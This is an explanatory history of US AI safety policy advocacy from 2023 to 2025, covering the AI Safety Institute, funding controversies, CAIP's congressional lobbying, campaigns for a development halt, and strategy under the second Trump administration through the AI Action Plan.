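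Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute could not make companies cooperate, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to new models before release.

In March 2024, press reports said some NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the choice of Paul Christiano to lead AI safety work at NIST's AI Safety Institute. At OpenAI, Christiano had helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and he had then founded a nonprofit that studied alignment. He had publicly put a substantial probability on AI taking over and killing most people. The staff and scientists feared that his links to EA and longtermism would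 compromise the institute's objectivity, and complained that political appointees had rushed the hire. The reports relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot tell how many people objected. The Commerce Department announced his appointment in April.

Part of the objection was that companies and courts rely on NIST's measurements because they think it has no agenda, and Christiano's well-known views about AI doom could damage that trust even if he tested models impeccably. But few people had his experience, and many of those who did shared some of his worries. A rule against hiring anyone with ties to the community would have left the institute short of experts in what it had to test. Members of Congress had already voiced concern about a possible research partnership between NIST and RAND.

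### The charge that EA money captured the debate

Researchers who study present harms from AI, such as biased decisions and lost privacy, thought they were losing a debate that money had skewed against them. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, who attended one of the Senate forums, told Politico that the network's fixation on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality" that people were experiencing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction".

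Venkatasubramanian's worry assumed that Congress takes up a technology rarely and briefly. If it used its one chance to legislate on AI to address extinction, people whom a biased algorithm had denied a loan or a job would wait years for another. RAND's spokesperson answered that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. That proved right in the executive branch, where Biden's order covered both. Congress passed neither a licensing law nor a broad law against algorithmic discrimination during Biden's term.

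The critics could point to large grants from Open Philanthropy. In spring 2023 it gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend at Matheny's discretion. It had supported CSET since CSET launched, and had made several grants to another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, including one for work by Paul Scharre, who later advocated licensing. RAND and CSET said donors did not control their conclusions. The Center for a New American Security said only that it took no institutional positions and accepted money for purposes consistent with its mission.

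Critics could also point to ties with the companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, though he promised to put any return into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Raji argued that licensing would entrench such companies, because only a few firms could afford to comply. Levine countered that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden the firms able to build them and would spare start-ups.

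The companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to require licences. Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, opposed them because they looked like "picking winners". Many experts in Open Philanthropy's network pushed for licensing even though an Anthropic founder had publicly rejected it, which would be odd if the network existed to serve Anthropic. But people can favour an incumbent without meaning to, and Raji's point about the cost of compliance doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

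Some rival AI companies were dismissive for other reasons. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, told VentureBeat that large language models posed no existential threat, and criticised a philosophy that could justify piling up personal wealth. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs saw both thoughtful concern and "less grounded fear-mongering". Both firms competed with Anthropic and would have been subject to any rules, so they had interests of their own. At RAND, the sociologist Marek Posard called the philosophical debate a distraction, but also said RAND was not set up to let anyone push an ideology.

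Critics documented that one funder had paid for a large share of the people whom Washington consulted about advanced AI. This does not show that the funder captured policy. Supporters and critics alike told Politico that the network had grown because government had so few technical staff of its own. A well-funded group will look dominant in a field where hardly anyone else has hired. In the EA Forum discussion of *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one commenter cited Elmore's complaint that EA institutions avoided paying for public campaigns for a pause because these might jeopardise their influence.

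### Did the order turn Republicans against AI safety?

Republicans attacked the order soon after Biden signed it. *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), published in The Federalist, accused "extremists" of using the executive branch to impose censorship and control on AI. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, objected that the order's more than a hundred pages would unleash "federal bureaucrats". In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

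After the 2024 election, many people in the AI safety community read that promise as a sign that Republicans opposed AI safety in general. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* (2024), the technology policy writer Dean Ball asked readers dismayed by the election result to keep an open mind.

The argument over who was to blame peaked in 2025 under Green-Lowe's post. One critic argued that advocates had not been partisan in any ordinary sense. They had taken technocratic proposals to whoever held power, which happened to be the Biden administration, and it had adopted some of them. The critic thought this by itself could produce "lasting Republican opposition" to a subject on which the party had not taken much of a side before. If so, the insider approach created that opposition by succeeding.

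Green-Lowe doubted that the opposition would last, attributing it to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done. He said the Republican staffers he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear the new administration's position. But he criticized the decision to seek the order more harshly than the critic had. He argued that advocates should first have found Republicans willing to endorse their proposals publicly, and that going around Congress to the president would "quickly and predictably backfire". In his view, doing so had made the follow-up laws harder to pass, and the order did little without them.

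In defence of an executive order, the critic argued that it was the only federal action available if Congress was unlikely to do anything significant soon and advanced AI might arrive first. Green-Lowe's own group had instead prepared bills for Congress to take up in a crisis, and he admitted he had never been optimistic that Congress would pass them immediately. He ended with the narrower claim that people could disagree about working with one party, but more work with both would do no harm.

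The published complaints support Green-Lowe's account of the cause. The Federalist and the Republican platform objected to censorship, left-wing ideas and red tape, which fit the order's sections on discrimination better than its rules on dangerous models. Some Republicans were meanwhile working on the risks themselves. Hawley had joined Blumenthal on licensing, Romney was frightened by what he had heard, and several of their colleagues had taken Horizon fellows. But the staffers Green-Lowe met were willing to see an AI safety lobbyist, so they may have been friendlier than most. Nobody appears to have measured Republican officials' views before and after the order, and no one can observe how they would have treated the same proposals in a bipartisan bill.

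So the order probably gave Republicans a target and made the subject look like Biden's, without creating their dislike of regulation. Later events also fit that reading. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but his administration kept the institute and its testing work. It did remove "safety" from the institute's name, which suggests the critic was at least right about the label.

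## The dispute over lobbying Congress openly, 2023 to 2025

### The first meetings with staffers

By spring 2023, hardly anyone in the AI safety community had told a congressional office that AI might cause human extinction. Akash Wasil learned this while helping the Center for AI Safety answer a Commerce Department request for comments on AI accountability. He wanted to know what policymakers would think of his ideas, but most of the AI governance people he asked had never spoken to a congressional staffer. He consulted 10 to 20 of them about going to Congress himself. Most thought the work was important and neglected but confusing. Several encouraged him, and one fairly prominent person told him not to do it.

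Wasil went anyway, in May and June. He described the trip that December in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a LessWrong dialogue in which he appears as Orpheus and a user called hath asks the questions. He had little policy experience and few contacts, but he sent a short email to technology staffers across Congress and got 50 to 70 meetings, mostly with junior and mid-level aides. In the meetings he introduced the center, described the security risks from advanced AI and sketched a licensing system. After the center released its one-sentence statement on extinction, he cited that too.

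Wasil had expected people to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but he met staffers who were curious and desperate for someone to explain what a language model was. Some already worried about something like Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. But those who worried seldom worked on the problem, and a typical staffer was glad that somebody else was thinking about it. About a tenth of offices were considering a serious role in AI legislation. Wasil counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and could help move a bill, and he thought finding such allies was probably most of what the trip achieved. He also pointed out that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, so none would have told him if he had wasted their time.

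Many asked for draft legislation, which he didn't have. He came away thinking that advocates should bring a draft bill and a one-page summary, since few people would read a response of more than 20 pages, like the center's.

Although there were many of these meetings, they were a limited test of blunt warnings, because Wasil usually mentioned losing control of superhuman AI as one item in a longer list of dangers. He later wished he had stressed it more. He also said the culture among AI safety people in Washington discouraged him and his peers from telling officials plainly what they believed. He thought this caution had gone too far, and that people overestimated how much was happening in private. "I don't think anyone has the ball," he said of Congress. He granted that some insiders would lose influence if they were fully direct, and that inept newcomers could do damage.

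In a later review of the dialogue, he wrote that officials no longer needed persuading that AI mattered for national security. Washington's usual response to a dangerous new technology is to make sure America gets it first. Advocates now had to explain why that approach fails if nobody can control the technology.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) opened in June 2023 to press Congress openly and full time for binding safety rules. It began with four volunteers who had no political experience, and most of them left soon after it made its first professional hires that winter. Green-Lowe, a former product-safety litigator, joined as legislative director and later took charge. He and a colleague, Jakub Kraus, had already met more than 50 staffers while drafting a model bill, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*.

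CAIP published that bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal more to Republicans, with more private auditing and less bureaucracy. Under the revised version, a company with one of the most advanced models would have to commission an outside audit before releasing it. A small new federal office would check the audit and could block the release if the audit was inadequate. Wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have to report those sales, and the largest data centres would have to secure their systems and know who their customers were. The government could sue over major security risks, and so could groups of people who had suffered at least $1 billion in damage. Officials would get emergency powers to act against an AI that was escaping human control.

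The bill did not call for a pause in AI development. Green-Lowe thought that an enforceable worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better than audits. But when CAIP's staff raised a ban or pause with congressional staffers, they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while discussing audits got them invited back. He also argued that the bill would make a later pause possible. The government had no list of the country's data centres and too few people who could judge which models were dangerous, so it would need months to enforce a halt.

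By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 congressional meetings. It had about ten employees, including two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks to staffers, and Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour at the exhibits. Three offices accepted its edits to their bills, such as giving a safety office more power, but none of those bills passed. CAIP was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check who their customers are.

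This is decent evidence of access, especially for a group whose staff averaged about six, but there is less evidence of influence. Green-Lowe would not name the three offices because doing so would have broken Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot check what the edits changed. A former CAIP staff member who later defended the group's work conceded that "we don't really know" whether it had an impact.

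CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year. In 2024 donors wrote six-figure cheques after half-hour video calls, but in 2025 its funding fell by more than half. By May it had about $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month, and it closed that year. Green-Lowe wanted to have a bill and trusted relationships ready for the next opening in Congress, because he believed the movement had wasted the one in spring 2023 by having no concrete policy to offer. Lawmakers took a sudden interest in September 2026, after CAIP had closed.

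### Green-Lowe's case for more advocacy

As the money ran out, Green-Lowe began a series of seven posts arguing that the whole movement spent too much on research and too little on advocacy. He wrote that the value of its governance work was roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of the advocacy behind them, so better ideas would add almost nothing if that power was close to zero.

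He thought good technical safety methods would mostly spread without help, because developers want AI that does what they intend. But developers will fight a law that costs them money, and lawmakers can't support a proposal they have never heard of. In December 2024 he met staff from at least five offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover employees of AI developers. The following April, a congressional office director asked him for material explaining what a data centre was.

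To show how little attention a proposal gets, Green-Lowe imagined a staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas. That leaves 500 hours for an area such as technology and telecommunications. If the area has 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if there are 25 proposals on AI, each gets one hour. After interruptions, he estimated, 20 or 30 minutes remain. His former colleague later mistakenly gave this as the time a staffer has for AI as a whole. The even division is unrealistic, because a staffer whose boss takes up one proposal may spend weeks on it and ignore the other 24. That makes it more valuable to find the few interested offices, as Wasil had tried to do.

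From public websites and LinkedIn profiles, Green-Lowe then estimated that US AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He left out CAIP's ten staff because he thought all of them would very likely need jobs in other fields soon. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He also tried assuming that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, half as effectively as a professional, and still got nearly three to one.

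He kept the list of names semi-private, partly because some organisations wanted to avoid attention, so few people could check his classifications. People repeated the number anyway, and *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives it as the ratio for American AI safety in general. Green-Lowe had excluded technical alignment researchers, and including them would have made the imbalance much larger.

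He thought the ratio was backwards because policy research helps only if somebody uses it. One surveyor can make a thousand builders more productive, but five surveyors can do little for a lone carpenter. The comparison best fits papers that nobody turns into a proposal, and he listed eleven published ideas that nobody had drafted in detail. It fits less well when officials consult researchers directly, as they did with RAND's in 2023.

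Green-Lowe's cost-benefit case was simpler. He valued a life at $1 million, so a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths would be worth $1 trillion. He compared this with costs of about $1 billion a year for the industry to comply with CAIP's policies and $60 million for the government to run them. The multiplication is correct, but he assumed the 0.1%. The calculation is also an argument for passing the law, and he did not estimate how much donations would raise the chance of it passing, which a donor choosing between lobbying and research would need to know.

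### Could advocacy backfire?

Green-Lowe accepted that rude or partisan advocates could do harm, but he thought this was easy to prevent. Advocates could listen politely, endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, and hire people from both. He thought an average of four hours' training per person would stop well-meaning progressives from comparing AI to climate change or COVID in front of Republicans. He worried little about provoking the industry, because any serious bill would provoke it whenever it appeared. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, so they were bound to notice such a bill.

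A commenter who worked in government relations thought this picture was too adversarial. Outside lobbyists usually serve many clients, and several at one firm had represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Green-Lowe replied that he was counting people who might spot a bill, not measuring influence. He still thought advocates were in conflict with any lobbyist whose current job was to work against AI safety, however friendly.

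The writer Anton Leicht warned that a failed bill can damage later ones. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a fairly modest AI safety bill, in 2024. Leicht suggested that policymakers elsewhere might conclude that the case for safety laws was weak if even California would not pass one. Green-Lowe answered that years of warnings without a bill would have looked insincere. He also estimated that a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support might produce working rules by October 2027, but that the date would slip to about 2030 if advocates first had to build that support. His answer makes a good case against waiting indefinitely, but it doesn't show that any particular bill is worth the risk of losing.

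Some critics were more worried that a flawed bill would pass. Congress seldom repeals its laws in full, which is one reason Green-Lowe preferred lobbying it to lobbying the White House, but this also meant that a bad rule could last for decades. CAIP's bill, for instance, relied partly on how much computation a developer used to train a model, a measure that could become obsolete. Green-Lowe pointed out that the bill created an office to update such thresholds, and his former colleague suggested that worried critics could ask for an expiry date.

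### Why funders said no

Green-Lowe named eight funders and donors that had turned CAIP down, among them Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. By his account, none offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other opportunities, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to promote AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding. At least one major donor described estimating how much good a group's proposed laws would do and then asking how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe thought this method should have favoured CAIP, because its laws were less likely to pass but would do much more good. Whether it did depends on how much less likely they were to pass, and neither side published an estimate.

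The former staff member set out to write about funders' hostility to advocacy but partly changed their mind. Several people who knew the funding world said that CAIP's own shortcomings explained more than that hostility did. It had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable roles and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about direction, and two of the founding team left early. One of them, Thomas Larsen, left in spring 2024, less than a year after the launch. Green-Lowe said Larsen had found political change harder than expected and doubted that CAIP could succeed in the time left before superintelligence. A funder might reasonably take that as a warning about the group without objecting to lobbying in general.

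Some funders also feared that a mediocre group would use up time that staffers might have given to a better one. Green-Lowe's own estimate of 20 or 30 minutes partly supports this concern. But attention can also grow; Foster attended other AI safety events after CAIP's demonstration day.

The government relations commenter thought that press coverage tying advocacy groups to their backers, such as Politico's, had made federal policy work riskier for well-known donors. Another reader suspected that funders with ties to AI companies avoided groups that might slow those companies down. Jaan Tallinn doesn't fit that theory well, since he was an early investor in Anthropic and helped to fund CAIP. Green-Lowe blamed the grant staff's professional backgrounds. He reviewed the grant staff at five large AI safety funders and counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and 5 people with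 political experience, close to the ratio he had found in the field. This fits his theory, but the ratios would also match if funders had good reasons to favour research and hired accordingly.

Tax law is a less personal explanation. CAIP was a 501(c)(4) organisation. Such groups can campaign for particular laws and candidates, but their donors get no tax deduction and many foundations cannot give to them. The former CAIP staff member estimated that direct advocacy received perhaps 2.5% of all AI safety funding, or about $20 million out of $800 million a year, but thought the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 15% because many political grants are never announced.

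The fullest public defence of quieter work came from Muehlhauser, in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, a collection of his short forum posts. He thought that most concrete progress on the worst risks, such as government AI safety institutes and controls on chip exports, had come from dozens of people working for years mostly out of sight. He argued that public argument could have only a limited effect while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. But he also called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He was nearly as pessimistic as the people who expected superintelligence to kill everyone, though less certain, and he wanted them to state their view loudly and repeatedly.

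Muehlhauser also disputed that a lack of money was holding back work with conservatives. Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but he said that other donors had millions of dollars available and that his team had searched for years and found few projects good enough. One critic replied that Muehlhauser had not met most of the people who could do such work, partly because of choices Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had made. Both could be right, since people rarely start organisations in a field where they expect the largest funder to refuse them.

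Some individual donors sided with the advocates. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), Michael Dickens saw a disturbingly high chance that superintelligent AI would arrive before alignment research succeeded, and was most optimistic about campaigning for rules to pause or slow development. In 2025 one reader gave CAIP $10,000. Another held back, reasoning that a group every major funder has rejected is more likely than most to be a poor use of donations.

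### Campaigning for a halt

While CAIP had asked for as much as it thought Congress would listen to, MIRI decided to ask for what it thought would prevent extinction. This was a reversal for the institute, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had once considered a worldwide halt impossible. But he called for one in *Time* magazine in 2023, and early the next year MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. According to *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024), Malo Bourgon became chief executive, Nate Soares moved from that job to president, and the communications team grew.

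In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set out to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It believed nothing less would prevent disaster, so it refused to bargain down its position the way policymakers usually do. Green-Lowe preferred "some progress toward a marginally helpful policy" to no progress toward the best one. The two approaches are compatible if audits would build the means to enforce a later halt, but MIRI's refusal makes more sense if audits would only reassure Congress that it had dealt with the problem. Congress had passed neither audits nor a halt, so nobody could test which effect audits would have.

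MIRI mostly addressed the public. It did some work in Washington, but a member of its communications team said its charitable status limited this. At the end of 2024, MIRI did not know how many of its past research donors would fund the new strategy, but it thought the new case might be easier to make because "we're nowhere near ready, so we shouldn't build it" takes less explaining than alignment theory. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares made that case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

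ControlAI, a campaign group that started in London, took a similar message to legislators in person. In May 2025 its adviser Leticia García published lessons from briefing more than 70 lawmakers in Britain. The briefings show that politicians will listen to a frank talk about extinction, but British lawmakers can agree with the warning without having to regulate the largest AI companies, most of which are American.

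PauseAI US relies more on volunteers. It wants a global treaty that bans AI at or above human level until someone knows how to keep it safe. By 2025 it had held over 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers, and it had more than 15 local groups, which taught people to contact their representatives. Its members also protest. At its 2026 conference they made signs, trained as lobbyists and then met congressional staffers, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026). They asked the staffers to back the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Hawley and Blumenthal that would require federal testing of advanced systems. They also wanted members of Congress to speak publicly about the danger of extinction and to call for a treaty with China that would stop frontier development.

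This agenda combined a demand that CAIP had found unusable with a bill closer to CAIP's own. The staffers asked useful questions, and some seemed engaged. But the attendee who described the meetings found it hard to judge how well they had gone, much as Wasil had three years earlier.

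## Adapting to the second Trump administration, November 2024 to December 2025

### Plans made for a Democratic White House

Many people in AI governance had expected Democrats to keep the White House in 2024, or had built their plans around that outcome because Democrats seemed more likely to regulate AI. Donald Trump's victory upset those plans, since his party had promised to repeal Biden's order and the community had few allies close to him. Eight days after the inauguration, *The Game Board has been Flipped* (Lintz, 2025) urged readers of the EA Forum to rethink what they were working on.

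Lintz had other reasons besides the election. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were predicting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work, would arrive within roughly three years, during Trump's term. Anyone who took those forecasts seriously could not simply wait for the next Democratic president. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also just matched OpenAI's newest kind of model at much lower cost, so plans that relied on a long American lead looked weaker.

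Lintz no longer expected much from a national version of California's SB 1047, work with European regulators, or treaties designed without Trump in mind. Lintz thought campaigns aimed at the public or right-leaning elites were more promising, as were proposals that suited Trump's faction and jobs inside the administration. But Lintz gave Democrats a 70% chance of winning back the House in 2026 and warned against alienating the left. Lintz suggested that some people might work for quick results while others pursued longer-term goals, but was unsure how to balance the two.

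Other writers had already proposed ways to appeal to Republicans. An EA Forum post from shortly after the election predicted that national security, followed by economic interests, would dominate any AI regulation for the next four years. It recommended projects that served both those interests and safety. For example, closer monitoring of the chip supply chain would reduce smuggling to China and teach the government how to oversee AI. The post described the Pentagon as a possible ally because it had far more money than the Commerce Department and Republicans were less likely to cut its budget. It added that new projects should at least not run directly against the administration's interests.

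AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, had spent months pitching AI risk to Republicans in case Trump won. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, which its staff published soon after the election, describes the meetings. The staff explained how little anyone knows about what happens inside an AI model, then raised poor security at the leading companies and Chinese theft of their technology. By their account, listeners who grasped this began suggesting responses themselves, such as more money for the AI Safety Institute. The staff also told Republicans that alignment need not slow anyone down, because a model that reliably does what people intend is more useful. They wanted a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They acknowledged that AE Studio does this kind of research itself, so the company stood to gain, and people who pitch ideas are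 poor judges of how persuasive they have been.

Dean Ball was also hopeful. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* he argued that Biden's officials had turned many Republicans against AI safety by mixing catastrophic risk with bias, the environment and other progressive causes. He saw an opportunity for Republicans to hire good technical people to study the worst risks instead, though he did not predict that they would. He also wondered whether a left-leaning movement would be willing to make narrow alliances.

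A more opportunistic LessWrong post in 2025 proposed influencing the staff of DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, by briefing them on AI risk or joining them. The post argued that orders from the top leave many details to the people who carry them out, and that DOGE's young programmers might understand the danger faster than most officials. It also argued that it would help for them to understand the AI Safety Institute's purpose if they were going to cut it. The post conceded that DOGE might not last, that its members' loyalty to Trump and Musk might outweigh any new concern about AI, and that the association could make AI safety look partisan. One reader thought DOGE's real purpose was to give Trump a pretext for firing officials who got in his way.

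The worry that DOGE would not last proved right. Musk left the government at the end of May, and by November the team no longer existed as a central body. Meanwhile, others in the community were publicly attacking planned cuts at NIST, the agency that housed the institute, as Meyer (2025) reported in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*.

### Leicht's case against flattery

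By spring 2025 most AI policy proposals contained a line or two about beating China or securing American leadership. Leicht, in *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, argued that much of this was obvious flattery and would fail, and mentioned people who called a project "America First" merely because it was in America. Officials had watched some of these groups promote regulation in left-of-centre terms for years, so Leicht expected them to notice a sudden change of language. Everybody else in Washington was also competing for the administration's favour, and AI policy groups were unusually bad at it. Most were young, with few staff who knew party politics and even fewer well-known Republicans who could vouch for them. Leicht also warned that a group once seen as a neutral expert could end up looking like a clumsy political operator.

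Leicht argued that even successful flattery would alienate Democrats, because Republicans would believe a group only if it made commitments that Democrats disliked. Democrats were then looking for a technology policy to set against Trump's. They might reject sensible safeguards because Republicans had endorsed them, or repeal them on returning to power, as Trump had done with Biden's. Leicht thought the most likely result was even worse, with groups changing no Republican minds but sounding right-wing enough to lose the Democrats.

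He also worried that if the groups' staff asked too early whether an idea suited the current Congress, they would discard ideas that the next one might pass. He thought that experts who repeated slogans about the AI race lent their authority to whatever else officials justified with those slogans.

This assumes that the years after Trump will matter. Leicht thought they would, because even if highly advanced AI arrived by 2028, governments would still have to decide how people used it. He accepted that anyone who expected AI to improve itself very rapidly before then might fairly dismiss most of his argument. Many of the people he was addressing expected something like that, but he asked them how far "learning to speak Republican" would get them in three years.

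Leicht did not object to working with Republicans on aims they already shared, such as competition with China, trusted manufacturing or protection for American workers. Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made a similar case in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. She wanted proposals that reduced AI risks and genuinely served another goal. A government that tests advanced models can spot both dangers and useful technology early, so ministers who care only about growth have a reason to pay for the testing. Preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks on power or water systems makes sense whatever one thinks about the risk of human extinction from AI. She also wanted people to draft regulation that had no chance of passing yet, so that it would be ready if an incident changed politicians' minds.

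Hardly anyone, then, defended feigning allegiance. AE Studio's staff also warned against it and wanted more actual conservatives to make the case. People disagreed about what to do with proposals that didn't fit the administration's agenda, such as a treaty with China or close oversight of the leading companies. The post on national security implied that people should not pursue these for now. Leicht thought groups that cared about them should stay independent or help Democrats write a platform, and Whittlestone wanted drafts prepared for later use.

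### Members who saw the administration as the danger

Some members thought nobody should help this administration at all. In *Are US EAs prepared for democratic backsliding*, an anonymous member argued that the Republican Party under Trump was no longer committed to democracy, and that AI magnates with political influence might use the state against safety advocates. The member also feared that EA would drop its work on global health, which helps many people in Africa, to protect its influence over AI. The member found keeping quiet morally repugnant, and also self-defeating because advocates have little room to work without democracy. *How can we stop Trump* called for open opposition and accused Trump of blocking effective AI governance because his donors didn't want it.

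This view threatened one of the main arguments for cooperation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an "entente" in which democracies would use a lead in AI to gain an advantage over authoritarian states. Some members replied that if the United States was itself becoming authoritarian, a stronger American lead might entrench a dictatorship. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* attacked the race narrative that the companies had promoted and Trump had embraced.

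In the EA Forum discussion *Is American democracy at risk*, one participant wanted members to press Amodei and Holden Karnofsky to stop talking about an entente and to cut ties with Palantir, a defence software company that works with Anthropic. Another doubted this would work, because it required Anthropic's leaders to act against their own interests and Amodei probably did not feel accountable to EA. The second participant also thought that even a damaged United States would stay less dictatorial than China. The first replied that if AGI arrived under Trump, everything might depend on how closely the AI companies had tied themselves to the security services.

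Others thought the fears were overblown. One did not believe Trump would seek a third term or openly defy a court, and hoped Trump would reduce the risk of nuclear war. A sceptic in the November 2024 thread *Averting autocracy in the United States of America* offered to bet at 90 to 10 that the next presidential election would be about as fair as recent ones. A critic replied that even a 1% chance of a rigged election would be alarming, and the sceptic explained that the odds included a margin for profit.

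A participant in that thread pointed out that anyone who hoped to deal with the administration would avoid posting anything very negative. The forum therefore probably understates members' hostility to Trump, especially among those with access. Lintz's division of labour also looks harder than it sounds, because an official courted by one effective altruist could easily find another calling for resistance.

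### The repeal and the renamed institute

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) justified this by saying the order had burdened companies and threatened American technological leadership. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency, was pleased to see the end of an order that "AI doomers & decels" had worked for. "Decels" is a mocking name for people who want to slow AI down.

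Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safeguards, responded mildly to Trump's repeal of Biden's AI executive order. Its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, said Trump still had "a strong foundation" for AI policy, dating back to an order from his first term (MacKenzie, *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*). When Trump signed a new order three days later, Gastfriend called it a placeholder (ARI, *Trump Issues AI Executive Order*). By contrast, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen blamed "tech libertarian extremists" for the repeal and called it a giant handout (Public Citizen, *Trump Revokes Biden's EO on AI, Increasing Risk to Americans*).

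ARI's restraint probably did little harm. Agencies had already finished most of the studies and guidance that Biden had ordered, and no one was going to persuade Trump to break a campaign promise. The main immediate loss for safety was the companies' duty to report test results.

The administration's language then grew harsher. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". A month later, NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported.

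ARI's president, Brad Carson, nevertheless welcomed the change. He said the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name and asked lawmakers to give it enough money and authority, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. According to FedScoop, the main job also looked much the same, since the centre would keep testing models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. People who cared about the testing had some reason to be relieved, because they had feared mass layoffs months earlier.

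### The AI Action Plan

Ball got to test his own optimism when he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he became the organising author of the AI Action Plan, which Trump published in July 2025. After leaving, he described the work in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. Agencies sent in comments on the draft, many of them contradictory, and for most of the process Ball settled the conflicts because he "held the pen". The office had almost no budget and only 25 or 30 staff. He found that being useful to people who needed an answer immediately mattered more than job titles, and he visited the agencies in person to build relationships.

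The plan pleasantly surprised many people in the AI safety community, who had expected the worst. It recommended research on interpretability (working out what happens inside AI models) and on controlling AI systems, and it gave CAISI a continuing role in testing. It also backed chip export controls and called for federally funded institutions to use robust screening of synthetic DNA orders.

Carson called the plan "cautiously promising" in Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was happy with much of it. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute liked parts but called it a "missed opportunity" to discuss losing control of AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) singled out the section on testing advanced models for national security risks, though companies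 still had no duty to test their models. It also noted that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried to ignore the plan's rhetoric and judge its proposals. His main complaint was that many of them would have little force. He later accepted the criticism that he should have made clear how terrible he found the rhetoric and the administration's overall direction. A reader disagreed and told him that plenty of people were already judging Trump, and that he would do more good by explaining how agencies could carry out the plan's best parts.

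The plan is the best evidence from 2025 that safety proposals could survive in a Republican White House. Most of its safety proposals covered aims that Leicht or Whittlestone would have counted as shared, such as testing, security and research. But Ball already had his own views on AI risk when he took the job. His role shows the value of having a sympathetic person draft policy, but it is weak evidence on whether other groups had gained anything by changing their vocabulary.

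### Chip sales

Export controls had seemed the policy on which AI policy groups and the administration were most likely to agree. The EA Forum post on national security predicted that the administration would keep and tighten them. Instead, in May 2025 officials scrapped the diffusion framework, a Biden-era rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, and backed large sales to the Gulf states. They justified this with the same language about winning the AI race that policy groups had used for months. Leicht saw this as an example of the political cover he had warned about, though he was careful not to suggest that AI policy groups had much power over such decisions.

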